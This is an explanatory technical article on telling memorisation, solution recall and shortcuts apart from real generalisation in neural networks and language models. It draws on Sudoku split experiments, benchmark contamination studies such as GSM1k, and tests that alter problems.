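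The need to memorise falls as examples of each type accumulate. Feldman and colleagues proved this for a simple task, deciding whether a point belongs to a cluster. If each point consists of d numbers and the learner has n examples from the cluster, an accurate learner must retain an amount of irrelevant information roughly proportional to d/n. Ten times as many examples reduce that amount to about a tenth. Some other problems don't require memorisation at all. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) shows that, for certain convex problems, a learner whose model reveals its training examples can be replaced with one that does not reveal them and generalises about as well.

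Memorised examples can even help with new combinations. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add three digits shown as images, with 9 the rarest digit. Networks that processed each image separately and then combined the results could add combinations they had never seen. A network that processed all three images together did much worse. Zhou and colleagues also added unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once in training. The networks that processed images separately could handle test problems with two of these characters, but only if they had memorised the training data, so they needed both stored facts about single symbols and a general method of addition.

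Feldman's argument applies only to answers that a learner can't predict from the other examples. The rules of Sudoku determine every answer, so a network that has found a complete method gains nothing by storing solutions. But Feldman notes that an answer also counts as unpredictable if a simple rule exists and the learner can't find it. A network with an incomplete Sudoku method might improve its test accuracy by memorising rare patterns from single training puzzles.

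## Checking whether test problems share solutions with training problems

A small train-test gap is good evidence against solution recall only if few test problems share a solution or template with the training problems. Anyone who has both sets can measure this overlap and can often split the problems to avoid it. Most studies instead split the problems at random. Removing exact duplicates then ensures that every test problem is new, but many may still share a solution with a training problem.

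### How many solutions a random split shares

The overlap depends mainly on how many training problems there are for each possible solution. Suppose a task has K equally common solutions and n training problems. A given solution is absent from the training set with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, so the expected share of test problems with a familiar solution is:

o = 1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ

For large K, this is about 63% with one training problem per solution, 95% with three and 99% with five.

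Komissarov (2026), in *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, measured the overlap in computer-generated Sudokus of three sizes. The smallest set had 1,700 training puzzles and 300 test puzzles, whose solutions all came from the 288 possible 4×4 grids. The formula gives an overlap of 99.7%, and the measured overlap was 298 of the 300 test puzzles. Komissarov also counted test solutions that become a training solution under a symmetry of Sudoku, such as renaming the digits or swapping two rows that pass through the same boxes.

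| Puzzle size | Test puzzles | Solution also in training | Solution in training up to symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 300 | 298 | 300 |
| 6×6 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| 9×9 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

Every test solution in the 6×6 split is a symmetric version of a training solution, which an ordinary search for duplicates would have missed. Komissarov explains that there are only about fifty essentially different 6×6 grids, so a random split of any useful size will have this overlap. He concludes that no 6×6 split can avoid it, but an evaluator could do so by holding out all the puzzles built on, say, ten of the fifty. For 9×9 Sudoku there are about 5.5 billion essentially different grids, so a random split of freshly generated puzzles usually avoids the overlap.

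A symmetric twin helps a network less than an exact copy does, because the twin is a different input grid to a network without the symmetry built in. But if augmentation renames digits at random during training, it may turn a training solution into the exact solution of a test puzzle.

In other tasks, too, a random split can produce test problems that share solutions with training problems. If a network trains on a random half of an addition table, about half of the remaining sums appear in training with the numbers swapped, such as 5 + 3 for 3 + 5. If a program generates 10,000 word problems from 100 templates, practically every test problem in a random split shares its template with training problems.

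### The gap of a network that recalls solutions

Suppose a network answers every training problem correctly. On test problems, it recalls the solution if that solution appeared in training, and otherwise answers correctly with probability c.

- Its training accuracy is 1.
- On the share o of test problems with a familiar solution, it is always right.
- On the remaining share, 1 − o, it is right with probability c.
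- Its test accuracy is therefore o + (1 − o)c.

Subtracting gives:

gap = 1 − o − (1 − o)c = (1 − o)(1 − c)

With o = 95% and c = 20%, test accuracy is 96% and the gap is 4 points, even though the network solves only one in five problems with a new solution. The table gives the gap in points for other values:

| Overlap (o) | c = 0% | c = 20% | c = 50% | c = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
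| 50% | 50 | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Suppose a fraction o of test problems share solutions with training problems. If the network is still learning, and its accuracy is a on familiar solutions in both sets and c on unfamiliar ones, the gap is (1 − o)(a − c), which can never exceed 1 − o. With 95% overlap, a network that relies on recalling solutions will therefore have a gap of at most 5 points at every checkpoint, and the gap will look stable for the whole run.

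We can estimate c from the gap, since c = 1 − gap/(1 − o), but the result is very imprecise. At 95% overlap, an error of 1 point in the gap changes c by 20 points. With 1,000 test problems, the 4-point gap above has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so c could be anywhere from 0 to 44%. Scoring the 50 test problems with new solutions separately gives a better estimate, but its margin of error is still about 11 points. The best approach is to build a larger test set in which every solution is new.

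### An experiment with held-out grids

Gao and Huang checked for shared solutions in 4×4 Sudoku. Before training, they randomly set aside 58 of the 288 solution grids. They trained small networks on 39,081 puzzles built on the other grids, then tested them on two sets of 1,500 puzzles. One set had new puzzles built on grids used in training, and the other had puzzles built on the held-out grids.

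The two sets matched in difficulty, which Gao and Huang measured by the number of waves needed to solve a puzzle. One wave fills every cell that has only one possible digit left, and a 4×4 puzzle takes one to five waves. Each set had 300 puzzles for each number of waves, and within each of these groups, the average number of empty cells differed between the two sets by at most 0.3.

Some of the networks were spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as nerve cells do. Others were ordinary networks of the same size. The main results were:

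| Network | New puzzles, familiar grids | Held-out grids |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, ordinary | 99.7% | 73.2% |
| Recurrent, spiking | 90.5% | 55.8% |
| Single pass, ordinary | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Single pass, spiking | 67.1% | 50.9% |
| One inference step in a supplied loop, spiking | 99.2% | 98.7% |

In a conventional random split by puzzle, nearly every test puzzle is on a grid seen in training. The ordinary recurrent network, which feeds the output of its hidden layer back into that layer, would therefore have scored about 99.7% on such a test, with a train-test gap of at most about 0.3 points. But it failed more than a quarter of the puzzles on held-out grids. Its accuracy there fell from 98.1% on one-wave puzzles to 47.9% on five-wave puzzles, so its method worked on new grids but was unreliable for long chains of inference.

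The network in the last row received the current board and learned to output only the cells that the next wave would fill. A separate program wrote those digits onto the board and ran the network again, up to eight times. The network had to identify which cells could be filled next, so recalling the grid would not have been enough. Its accuracy was almost the same on familiar and held-out grids, which is strong evidence that it had learned the inference step. Gao and Huang supplied the loop and the correct result of each wave, so the network did not discover the whole procedure.

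The loop and the wave-by-wave training both mattered. A spiking network with the loop, but trained to output the full solution each time, scored 87.8% on familiar grids and 69.1% on held-out ones. A spiking recurrent network trained wave by wave, but without the loop, scored 97.4% on familiar grids and 69.4% on held-out ones. The non-spiking version of this recurrent network did much better on held-out grids, at 92.6%.

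In an earlier exploratory study, Gao and Huang split the data by puzzle. Their recurrent network solved 91.3% of test puzzles and their single-pass network 55.4%, an apparent advantage of 36 points for recurrence. On held-out grids, the spiking versions of the two networks differed by only 5 points. Gao and Huang concluded that the earlier advantage was mostly in recalling training material.

### Near-duplicates and stricter splits

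The higher scores on familiar grids came from shared solutions rather than near-duplicate puzzles. For 67% of the test puzzles on these grids, the training set contained the same puzzle with extra digits already filled in, so Gao and Huang scored the remaining puzzles separately. On three-wave puzzles from familiar grids, the spiking recurrent network solved 96.0% of those without such a near-duplicate and 93.3% of those with one, compared with 51.7% on held-out grids.

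Holding out individual grids still leaves symmetric twins in training. Renaming the four digits in all 24 possible ways sorts the 288 grids into 12 classes of 24, and every held-out grid turned out to be a relabelling of some training grid. Gao and Huang therefore ran a group split, which keeps related problems on the same side. They used eight classes for training, one for validation and three for testing. Only the spiking networks took part:

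| Spiking network | Familiar grids | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| One inference step in a supplied loop | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Supplied loop, full-solution target | 94.8% | 50.3% |
| Recurrent | 92.4% | 33.7% |
| Single pass | 72.0% | 44.8% |

The recurrent network's accuracy fell from 55.8% on held-out grids to 33.7% on held-out classes. Its training set was about 13% smaller, but that is unlikely to explain a 22-point drop. The network that learned one inference step was barely affected, but this result depended on a well-chosen learning rate. At the rate Gao and Huang first planned to use, the same design scored 72.0% on held-out classes and 89.8% on familiar grids.

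Holding out whole groups of grids can change the difficulty of a test set as well as its novelty. A third split looks even stricter but produced much higher scores. When rearranging rows and columns is counted along with the other symmetries, there are only two types of grid, with 192 and 96 members. Gao and Huang trained the spiking recurrent network on the larger type and tested it on the smaller, where it scored 92.9%. Puzzles on the smaller type never take more than three waves, and they are easier for this network even at equal depth. In the main experiment, it solved 91.3% of three-wave puzzles on held-out grids of the smaller type and 41.4% on the larger. Gao and Huang suspect that the smaller type's extra symmetry makes it easier to complete from partial patterns, but they did not test this.

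Gao and Huang also acknowledge several limits. Because 4×4 Sudoku has only two types of grid, no split can test entirely new structures at every level of difficulty. The results do not cover puzzles that need harder techniques. Gao and Huang added the class and type splits after completing their planned analysis, and used three training runs for each.

### How to build a group split

1. List the symmetries. These are changes to a problem that leave its answer the same or change it in a predictable way. For Sudoku, they are renaming digits, certain rearrangements of rows and columns, and swapping rows with columns. Addition allows the two numbers to change places, and a logic puzzle allows new names and a different order of clues.
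2. Reduce every problem and every solution to a standard form, so that all symmetric versions become identical.
3. Remove duplicate problems, using the standard forms.
4. Put all problems with the same standard solution or template into one group.
5. Assign whole groups at random to training, validation and test.
6. Augment the training problems only after the split.
7. Compare the difficulty of the sets, and adjust the test sample if they differ.
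8. Make a second test set of new problems from the training groups, and report accuracy on both.

The standard form for digits is easy to compute by reading a completed grid from the top left and renaming the digits in order of first appearance. The 4×4 grid with rows 3142, 4231, 1324 and 2413 becomes 1234, 3412, 2143 and 4321, and so does every other renaming of its digits. To handle rearrangements too, a program can try each one, rename the digits and keep the result that comes first in numerical order. A 9×9 grid has 3,359,232 rearrangements, and Komissarov checked all of them. Trying every renaming of the digits as well would have multiplied the work by 362,880.

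The validation set needs the same check for shared solutions as the test set. If it overlaps with the training set in this way, choosing the checkpoint with the best validation score may favour one that relies on recall.

Duplicates tend to inflate test scores more for models that can store many examples. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) tested this on a large collection of tabular data sets by adding copies of test rows to the training data. At 10% duplication, scores were inflated by an average of 0.37 standard deviations for naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, and 1.11 for decision trees, which can easily fit single rows. Roth also found that random splits can hide a mismatch between the test and the intended use, such as predicting future cases. The study did not cover puzzles, and Roth leaves open whether the results apply to images or text.

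The number of original puzzles is more informative than the total number of problems. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) lists 1,001,000 training items for Sudoku-Extreme, which matches the usual 1,000 puzzles plus their altered copies. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) describes a test set of 500 Sudokus generated from only eight originals by symmetry. If the 500 Sudokus were independent, the standard error at 90% accuracy would be 1.3 percentage points, but with only eight originals it could be as high as 10.6.

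A train-test split with no shared solutions can rule out recall of solutions, but it doesn't show how a network works. On Komissarov's 9×9 puzzles, a network trained without augmentation solved at most one of 180 test puzzles in each of three runs. When the training program renamed digits at random, accuracy rose to 96.5%. The network could not have recalled the test solutions, because none matched a training solution or a symmetric version of one. But it settled 94–96% of the grid in its first pass, and a separate program rejected invalid answers, so the result is not evidence of step-by-step deduction.

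### The Sudoku-Extreme split

When Wang and colleagues built Sudoku-Extreme, the dataset used for the published HRM and TRM scores, they ensured that no test puzzle is an equivalent transformation of a training puzzle. They gathered more than 4 million puzzles and put 90% in training and 10% in test. The 1,000 puzzles usually used for training are a sample from the 90%.

This does not show how many solutions the training and test puzzles share. Two puzzles with different given digits can have the same completed grid even if no symmetry turns one into the other. Wang and colleagues do not report how often that happens. It could be fairly common if the collection contains families of hard puzzles that differ in only a few given digits.

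A large overlap in solutions is still unlikely for networks trained on 1,000 puzzles, because each training solution would have to fit about 400 test puzzles to cover 95% of the 422,786 in the test set. Recall of whole solutions is therefore a poor explanation for the 91.2% test accuracy of Glass and colleagues' network. That explanation is harder to dismiss for networks trained on all 3.8 million puzzles. Counting the solutions that the training and test sets share, with symmetric solutions treated as the same, would settle the question.

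The protection also applies only to the official split. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) uses the first million puzzles for training, the next 1,000 for validation and the next 1,000 for testing. The official test set has fewer than a million puzzles, so at least some of the training puzzles must come from the official training set, which may contain symmetric versions of the same puzzle. The paper also tests its models on easier Sudokus from Kaggle to see whether they generalise. Wang and colleagues also drew on Kaggle puzzles, so some of those test puzzles may have been in the training data.

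### GSM1k, a fresh test for language models

A pretrained language model has usually trained on much of the public web, which may include the benchmark itself. An evaluator can't calculate this overlap, called contamination, without the training data. One solution is to write new problems.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k as a counterpart to the school mathematics test GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a specified number of steps. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed a check in which a second person had to reach the same answer, and 1,375 of those passed a final audit. The researchers then discarded some to match the numerical size of the answers in GSM8K, which left 1,205 problems.

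They checked the match in three ways:

- People who had to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems, so the new test was if anything slightly easier.
- Two language models whose training data predate GSM8K scored about the same on both.

Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The margin of error on this difference is about 3 points for a single model near 80% accuracy, so small drops in individual models could be due to chance. Consistent drops across a family are stronger evidence of a real difference.

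Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that some had partly memorised the test. Zhang and colleagues do not think contamination is the whole explanation, because one of the most overfit models assigned the test text a relatively low probability. Developers may also have trained on very similar problems or chosen checkpoints by their GSM8K scores.

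Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues concluded that many of the most overfit models could still reason, though less well than their benchmark scores suggested. Models can't solve the new problems by recalling the exact questions. However, the problems may share templates with GSM8K, since their writers worked from its examples, so models could still solve them by recalling a solution template.

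### Duplicates that text filters miss

Developers commonly remove training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested how well this works on Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. They found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for one stage of the model's training. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected the error.

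They also searched for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that look different from a test problem but teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. A language model judged which pairs were duplicates. It missed some, so these shares could be too low. They could also be too high, because one false alarm among hundreds of pairs is enough to count a problem as having a duplicate. A second, stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which reduces that risk. No published filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and the method that Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed less than 1%.

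Such duplicates can raise test scores without widening the train-test gap. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested it on the original problems from both halves:

| Training data | Trained half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
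| Rewritten problems with the same logic | 85.8% | 86.2% |

Accuracy rose by about 20 points, yet the two halves of the benchmark never differed by more than 1 point. On a related detective benchmark, accuracy stayed at about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the gains extend to the rest of the benchmark but not to similar tasks. The evidence that the gains don't transfer is weak, since the model was close to guessing on the detective benchmark and may have been unable to show any improvement. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems produced the more familiar gap, with 63.0% accuracy on the trained half and 48.8% on the other.

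In a more realistic test, only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were rewritten MuSR problems, with four versions of each problem in the trained half. In all three models, accuracy on the other half was still 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning. For Olmo 3, part of that difference arose because the clean model's accuracy fell.

Training data can contain the facts needed to solve a test problem even when it doesn't contain the problem itself. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, examined Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about 4 million tables. The training data included all 753 rows of one benchmark data set, with their answers. In another data set, the task was to give the day of the week of an exercise class from details that included the date. Gorla and Puduppully found none of those classes in the training data,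 so a search for copied rows would not have flagged the data set. But for one sample date, they found 844 records in unrelated tables that paired it with the correct weekday. The model scored 99.4%, and it could have done so by recalling dates without any calendar arithmetic.

### What developers disclose

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed one leading model from each of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. Outsiders had enough information to judge the overlap for nine of the models, because four developers had released their training data and five had published an analysis or described how they filtered the data beforehand. Three more developers provided information when the researchers contacted them. The review did not assess the quality of the methods.

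Anthropic was among the developers with no published analysis in that review, but it described its filtering method when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The same method removed less than 1% of the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data. A developer's assurance that it filtered out benchmark text is therefore weak evidence that the solutions are new to the model.

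## Testing the model on changed problems

To find a shortcut, a tester has to change the problems so that the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. A shortcut works equally well on training and test problems from the same source, so a random split can't expose it, even with no duplicates or shared solutions. A larger test set or a group split doesn't help either. For example, if no addition problem in a collection needs a carry, holding out whole templates still leaves a test set without carries.

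A model can do well on one kind of changed problem and badly on another. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), researchers trained a transformer to detect fake news. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model flags most of the fake articles and few of the real ones. When they held out whole topics, the selected checkpoint had an F1 of 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics and 0.2592 on the new topics. Part of this fall may come from a different share of fake articles in the new topics, but measures that allow for this also put the transformer well below a simple linear model, which it had beaten on familiar topics. When the test articles instead came from a different period, F1 was still 0.9922, so testing only on a different period would have missed the problem.

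### Five changes and their predicted effects

| Change | Example | Rule learning | Solution recall | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different generator | Logic problems produced by another method | Same accuracy at equal difficulty | Falls if fewer solutions are familiar | Falls if the pattern is less reliable |
| Larger size or depth | Seven-digit sums after training on five digits | Holds until the network runs out of steps or capacity | Falls sharply, because stored solutions no longer fit | Falls unless the pattern also holds at the new size |
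| One altered fact that changes the answer | One statement replaced in a logic puzzle | Gives the new answer | Often gives the old answer | Gives the old answer if the pattern is unaffected |
| Reworded surface | New names in a word problem | No change, if the model understands the wording | Falls if recognition depends on the wording | Falls only if the pattern was in the wording |
| Removed cue | Equal numbers of true and false answers at every problem length | No change | Little change if the solutions are still familiar | Falls towards guessing |

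GSM1k's newly written problems and the Sudokus on held-out grids were tests of this kind. The right baseline is accuracy on unchanged test problems, since a comparison with training problems would mix the effect of the change with the ordinary train-test gap. It also helps to record the wrong answers, because a model that gives the old answer to an altered problem is probably recalling it, while one that makes scattered errors may be applying a method badly.

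In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained on problems that required following a chain for at most four steps solved every test problem of up to eleven steps, which is consistent with rule learning. Many other results are less favourable. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) found that performance dropped sharply when the task, length or format changed, both in models trained for the experiment and in leading language models of the time.

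### One logic task, two generators

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) give a clear, though dated, example of changing the problem generator. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, they trained BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on simple logic problems. Each problem lists some facts ("Alice is happy") and some rules ("If someone is happy and careful, then they are sad"), and asks whether another statement follows. Problems range in depth from 0 to 6 steps of inference.

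The researchers generated problems in two ways. In the rules-first method, they picked facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements follow. In the answers-first method, they chose which statements were true and then picked facts and rules that agreed. Both methods can produce every problem in the task, but with different frequencies. The researchers generated 560,000 problems with each method and split each group into training, validation and test sets.

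| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 66.9% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 69.2% |
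| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | Modified answers-first | 98.1% | 97.2% | 92.5% | 80.3% | 65.8% | 55.6% | 55.2% |

Each network is nearly perfect on new problems from its own source and much worse on problems from the other source. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop, since a network trained on either source can solve that source's problems. The improvement from training on both sources did not hold when the researchers slightly modified the answers-first method to produce more alternative proofs. Accuracy at depth 6 then fell to 55.2%, not much better than guessing between true and false.

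Zhang, Li and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of the inference, and this version solved every problem up to depth 10. BERT can therefore represent a solution to the whole task, so the trained model's failure came from what it learned.

One of the cues was the number of rules, because a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules. In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules but for 92.7% of those with 80. The researchers removed this cue by balancing true and false answers for problems with up to 80 rules. At depth 6, the network trained on the original data scored 95.5% on the original problems and 88.3% on the balanced ones.

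They attribute this whole drop of 7.2 points to the lost cue. That probably overstates the cue's effect, because a network trained on balanced data also scored 2.6 points lower on the balanced problems, although it had little reason to rely on the number of rules. The balanced problems may be somewhat harder. Still, training on balanced data raised accuracy on answers-first problems at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, which suggests that the cue had made a better method harder to learn.

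Removing every such cue is impractical. Among rules-first problems with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% of the answers were "true". Also fixing the average length of the rules within a narrow range raised this to 97.5%, and fixing the number of rules at 58 raised it to 99.1%. If a share p of the answers in such a group is "true", balancing the group without shrinking it requires generating this many times as many problems:

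1 / (2(1 − p))

That is about 5 times as many for the first group, 20 times for the second and 56 times for the third. These figures also show how a network could be nearly perfect on some problems just by combining a few counts, without any inference.

### A recent counterpart

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found the same pattern with current methods. The network is given a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines, and must determine for every pair of points whether a path connects them. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points and counted a graph as solved only if the network answered correctly for every pair.

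Accuracy was almost perfect on new random graphs but nearly zero on two other kinds: graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, and graphs made of two separate groups of ten points with every pair inside a group joined. Adding layers and searching for better training settings did not help. The model's shortcut was to count each point's lines, because two points with many lines are usually connected in a random graph. This fails on the graphs with two groups, where every point has nine lines but no path connects the groups.

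Ye and colleagues fixed this by training only on graphs in which connected points were at most nine steps apart. The network then also succeeded on the two chains. A two-layer network can't follow longer paths, so including many of them in the training data had favored guessing from the number of lines.

Training on problems with shortcuts can also make a language model worse at similar problems without them. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tested this on questions about what characters in a story believe. Training a model with 3 billion weights on a set of questions prone to shortcuts raised its accuracy on questions of that kind from 49.5% to more than 93%, but its accuracy on another test of the same ability fell from 38.5% to below 33%.

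### Accuracy below chance

In another older experiment, *Pointer Value Retrieval*, Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) held out combinations instead of changing the generator. They gave image classifiers a square of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer: 0–3 points to the top-right digit, 4–6 to the bottom-left and 7–9 to the bottom-right. When the problems were split randomly into training and test sets, two standard networks reached 100% accuracy on both.

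The researchers then removed the digits 1–3 from the top right position in the training set, 4–6 from the bottom left, and 7–9 and 0 from the bottom right. The training set still contained every pointer and every digit. The test set contained only the missing cases. Training accuracy was again 100%, but test accuracy fell below chance, which is 10% for ten digits.

Accuracy below chance means the networks had learned something that misled them. In the reduced training set, a pointer of 0–3 never led to the answer 1, 2 or 3, so the networks learned to give those answers very low scores. In the test set, every problem with a pointer of 0–3 had one of those three answers.

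The networks trained on the random split were different networks, and their training data lacked the misleading pattern, so this result does not show that they used a shortcut. This kind of holdout tests what a network design learns from restricted data. It requires a new training run, whereas researchers can test an existing checkpoint by changing the generator.

Recent transformers do better on held-out combinations, though unevenly. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained models on chains of two operations, leaving out one pair of operations at a time. Accuracy on the other pairs was 88–94% whichever pair was left out. Accuracy on four of the left-out pairs ranged from 28.2% to 73.2%, compared with 7.2% for kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from similar training cases. The models had therefore learned something that carried over to new combinations,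 but not a dependable rule.

### Knights and Knaves

One way to test a model for memorized answers is to change one fact in a puzzle. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In each puzzle, two to eight people each make a statement, and the solver must work out who is a knight and who is a knave. A program replaced one statement, or part of one, and kept the altered puzzle only if it had exactly one solution and that solution differed from the original.

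Their memorisation score is:

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the alteration. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those once they are altered, the ratio is 0.6. The score is 0.36, because the model solves 36 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, mostly on 1,000 puzzles for each number of people. GPT-4o mini reached nearly 100% accuracy on the easier training puzzles. Memorisation scores were around 50% on training puzzles with eight people. Rewording the puzzles had less effect than changing their logic.

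A score above zero does not by itself prove memorisation. A model that has stored nothing and solves each version of a puzzle independently with probability g would score g(1 − g), which can be as high as 25%. A score of 50% is clearly above that. Xie and colleagues also see signs of memorisation in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored just over 30% on three-person puzzles without any fine-tuning. That result is much less convincing, because the standard error with 100 puzzles is almost 5 points.

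The highest score, about 80% for Llama 3 8B, came from swapping the two roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. This score is weak evidence of stored answers, because a model that reasoned perfectly but ignored the new definition would get every person wrong. The researchers consider this change somewhat adversarial and include it mostly for reference.

Fine-tuning also improved accuracy on new puzzles. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the final answers, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing would solve one in 256. Llama 3 8B, trained in the same way, solved 87% of three-person puzzles, though its training set contained none. The models had therefore stored many answers and also learned a method that worked on new puzzles. Xie and colleagues call this reasoning but leave open whether the models learned shortcut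 rules that solve only some puzzles.

One of their arguments that the models reason is weaker. Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer was wrong, and they suggest that it learned from the people whose roles were still correct. But with five people, their procedure makes 60% of the roles wrong on average. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to present an answer. GPT-4o mini did not improve when all the training answers to five-person puzzles were wrong.

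The first version of the paper said that fine-tuned models "fail" on slightly altered puzzles. In the version published in December 2025, which adds a second type of logic puzzle, Xie and colleagues say the models "struggle" with them. "Struggle" fits the scores better, because a model that scores 50% may still solve many puzzles in both their original and altered forms.

### Training on the test set

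Another approach keeps the test problems the same and changes the training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a language model on a benchmark's training split and another on its test split, then scored both on the test split. Their measure is the relative difference:

(accuracy after training on the test split − accuracy after training on the training split) / accuracy after training on the test split

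This resembles a leave-one-out memorisation score for the whole test set at once. Because both copies answer the same problems, no difference in difficulty can distort the result. The figures for Qwen2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were:

| Benchmark | Before training | Reinforcement learning: training / test split | Relative difference | Supervised fine-tuning: training / test split | Relative difference |
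|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% / 74.0% | −0.1% | 42.0% / 64.2% | 34.6% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% / 91.9% | 0.2% | 75.4% / 79.0% | 4.7% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% / 42.6% | 0.7% | 23.5% / 36.8% | 36.0% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% / 75.6% | 0.5% | 35.5% / 52.2% | 32.0% |

The supervised fine-tuning figures for the training split come from models trained on worked solutions. When a 3-billion-parameter model was included, the relative difference ranged from −0.8% to 1.1% under reinforcement learning and from 4.7% to 36.0% under supervised fine-tuning.

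Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are redundant. They argue that if training on the test problems gives no advantage, success on unseen problems is no longer a useful measure of generalisation. But the same benchmarks produced large differences under supervised fine-tuning, so the training method must at least partly explain the lack of advantage.

Reinforcement learning may store few answers. The 3-billion-weight model scored 62.2% on the MATH test set before training and only 64.6% after training on those same problems. A model that had memorised the answers would have scored far higher. The model has little chance to memorise them because the method never shows it the correct solution. If all five of its attempts at a problem are wrong, comparing them teaches it nothing about the answer. A near-zero difference is then good evidence against example memorisation, but it shows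 little about shortcuts or the quality of the benchmark.

The supervised figures should also be read with caution. Most of these models did worse after training than before, even on test problems they had trained on. On HeadQA, both model sizes have the same scores before training and after training on the test split, which may be an error in the table.

The study also trained models on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems and tested them on five groups of problems increasingly distant in meaning from the training set. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points over the untrained version on the nearest group and lost 2.5 on the farthest. The smaller model gained 2.25 points on the nearest group and lost 3.75 on the farthest. Each group has only 80 problems, so a loss of 3.75 points is three problems. If one answer in ten switched between right and wrong, the standard error of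 the change would be about 3.5 points. The steady decline across the groups is therefore better evidence than the losses on the farthest group, and it supports the claim that the gains were narrow more than the claim that training did harm.

A final test replaced a standard rule in each problem with an invented one, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. In the examples that Chen and colleagues describe, the models applied the familiar rule instead of the new one. They call this recitation, but it is recall of a general rule rather than a training problem, and a model could do it while calculating everything correctly. They give no scores for the untrained models on these problems, so the failure may be unrelated to reinforcement learning.

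### TRM and its puzzle identifiers

A change can also remove information that any solver would need. For example, when Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the identifiers of the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles with blank or random ones, TRM's accuracy fell from 40% to zero.

Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the identifier acts as a key that retrieves a stored procedure for one puzzle, and the shared network then carries out that procedure. They did not examine the network's internals, so this is a hypothesis. They add that the evaluation puzzles have different identifiers from the training puzzles, so the network is not looking up the answers to training puzzles.

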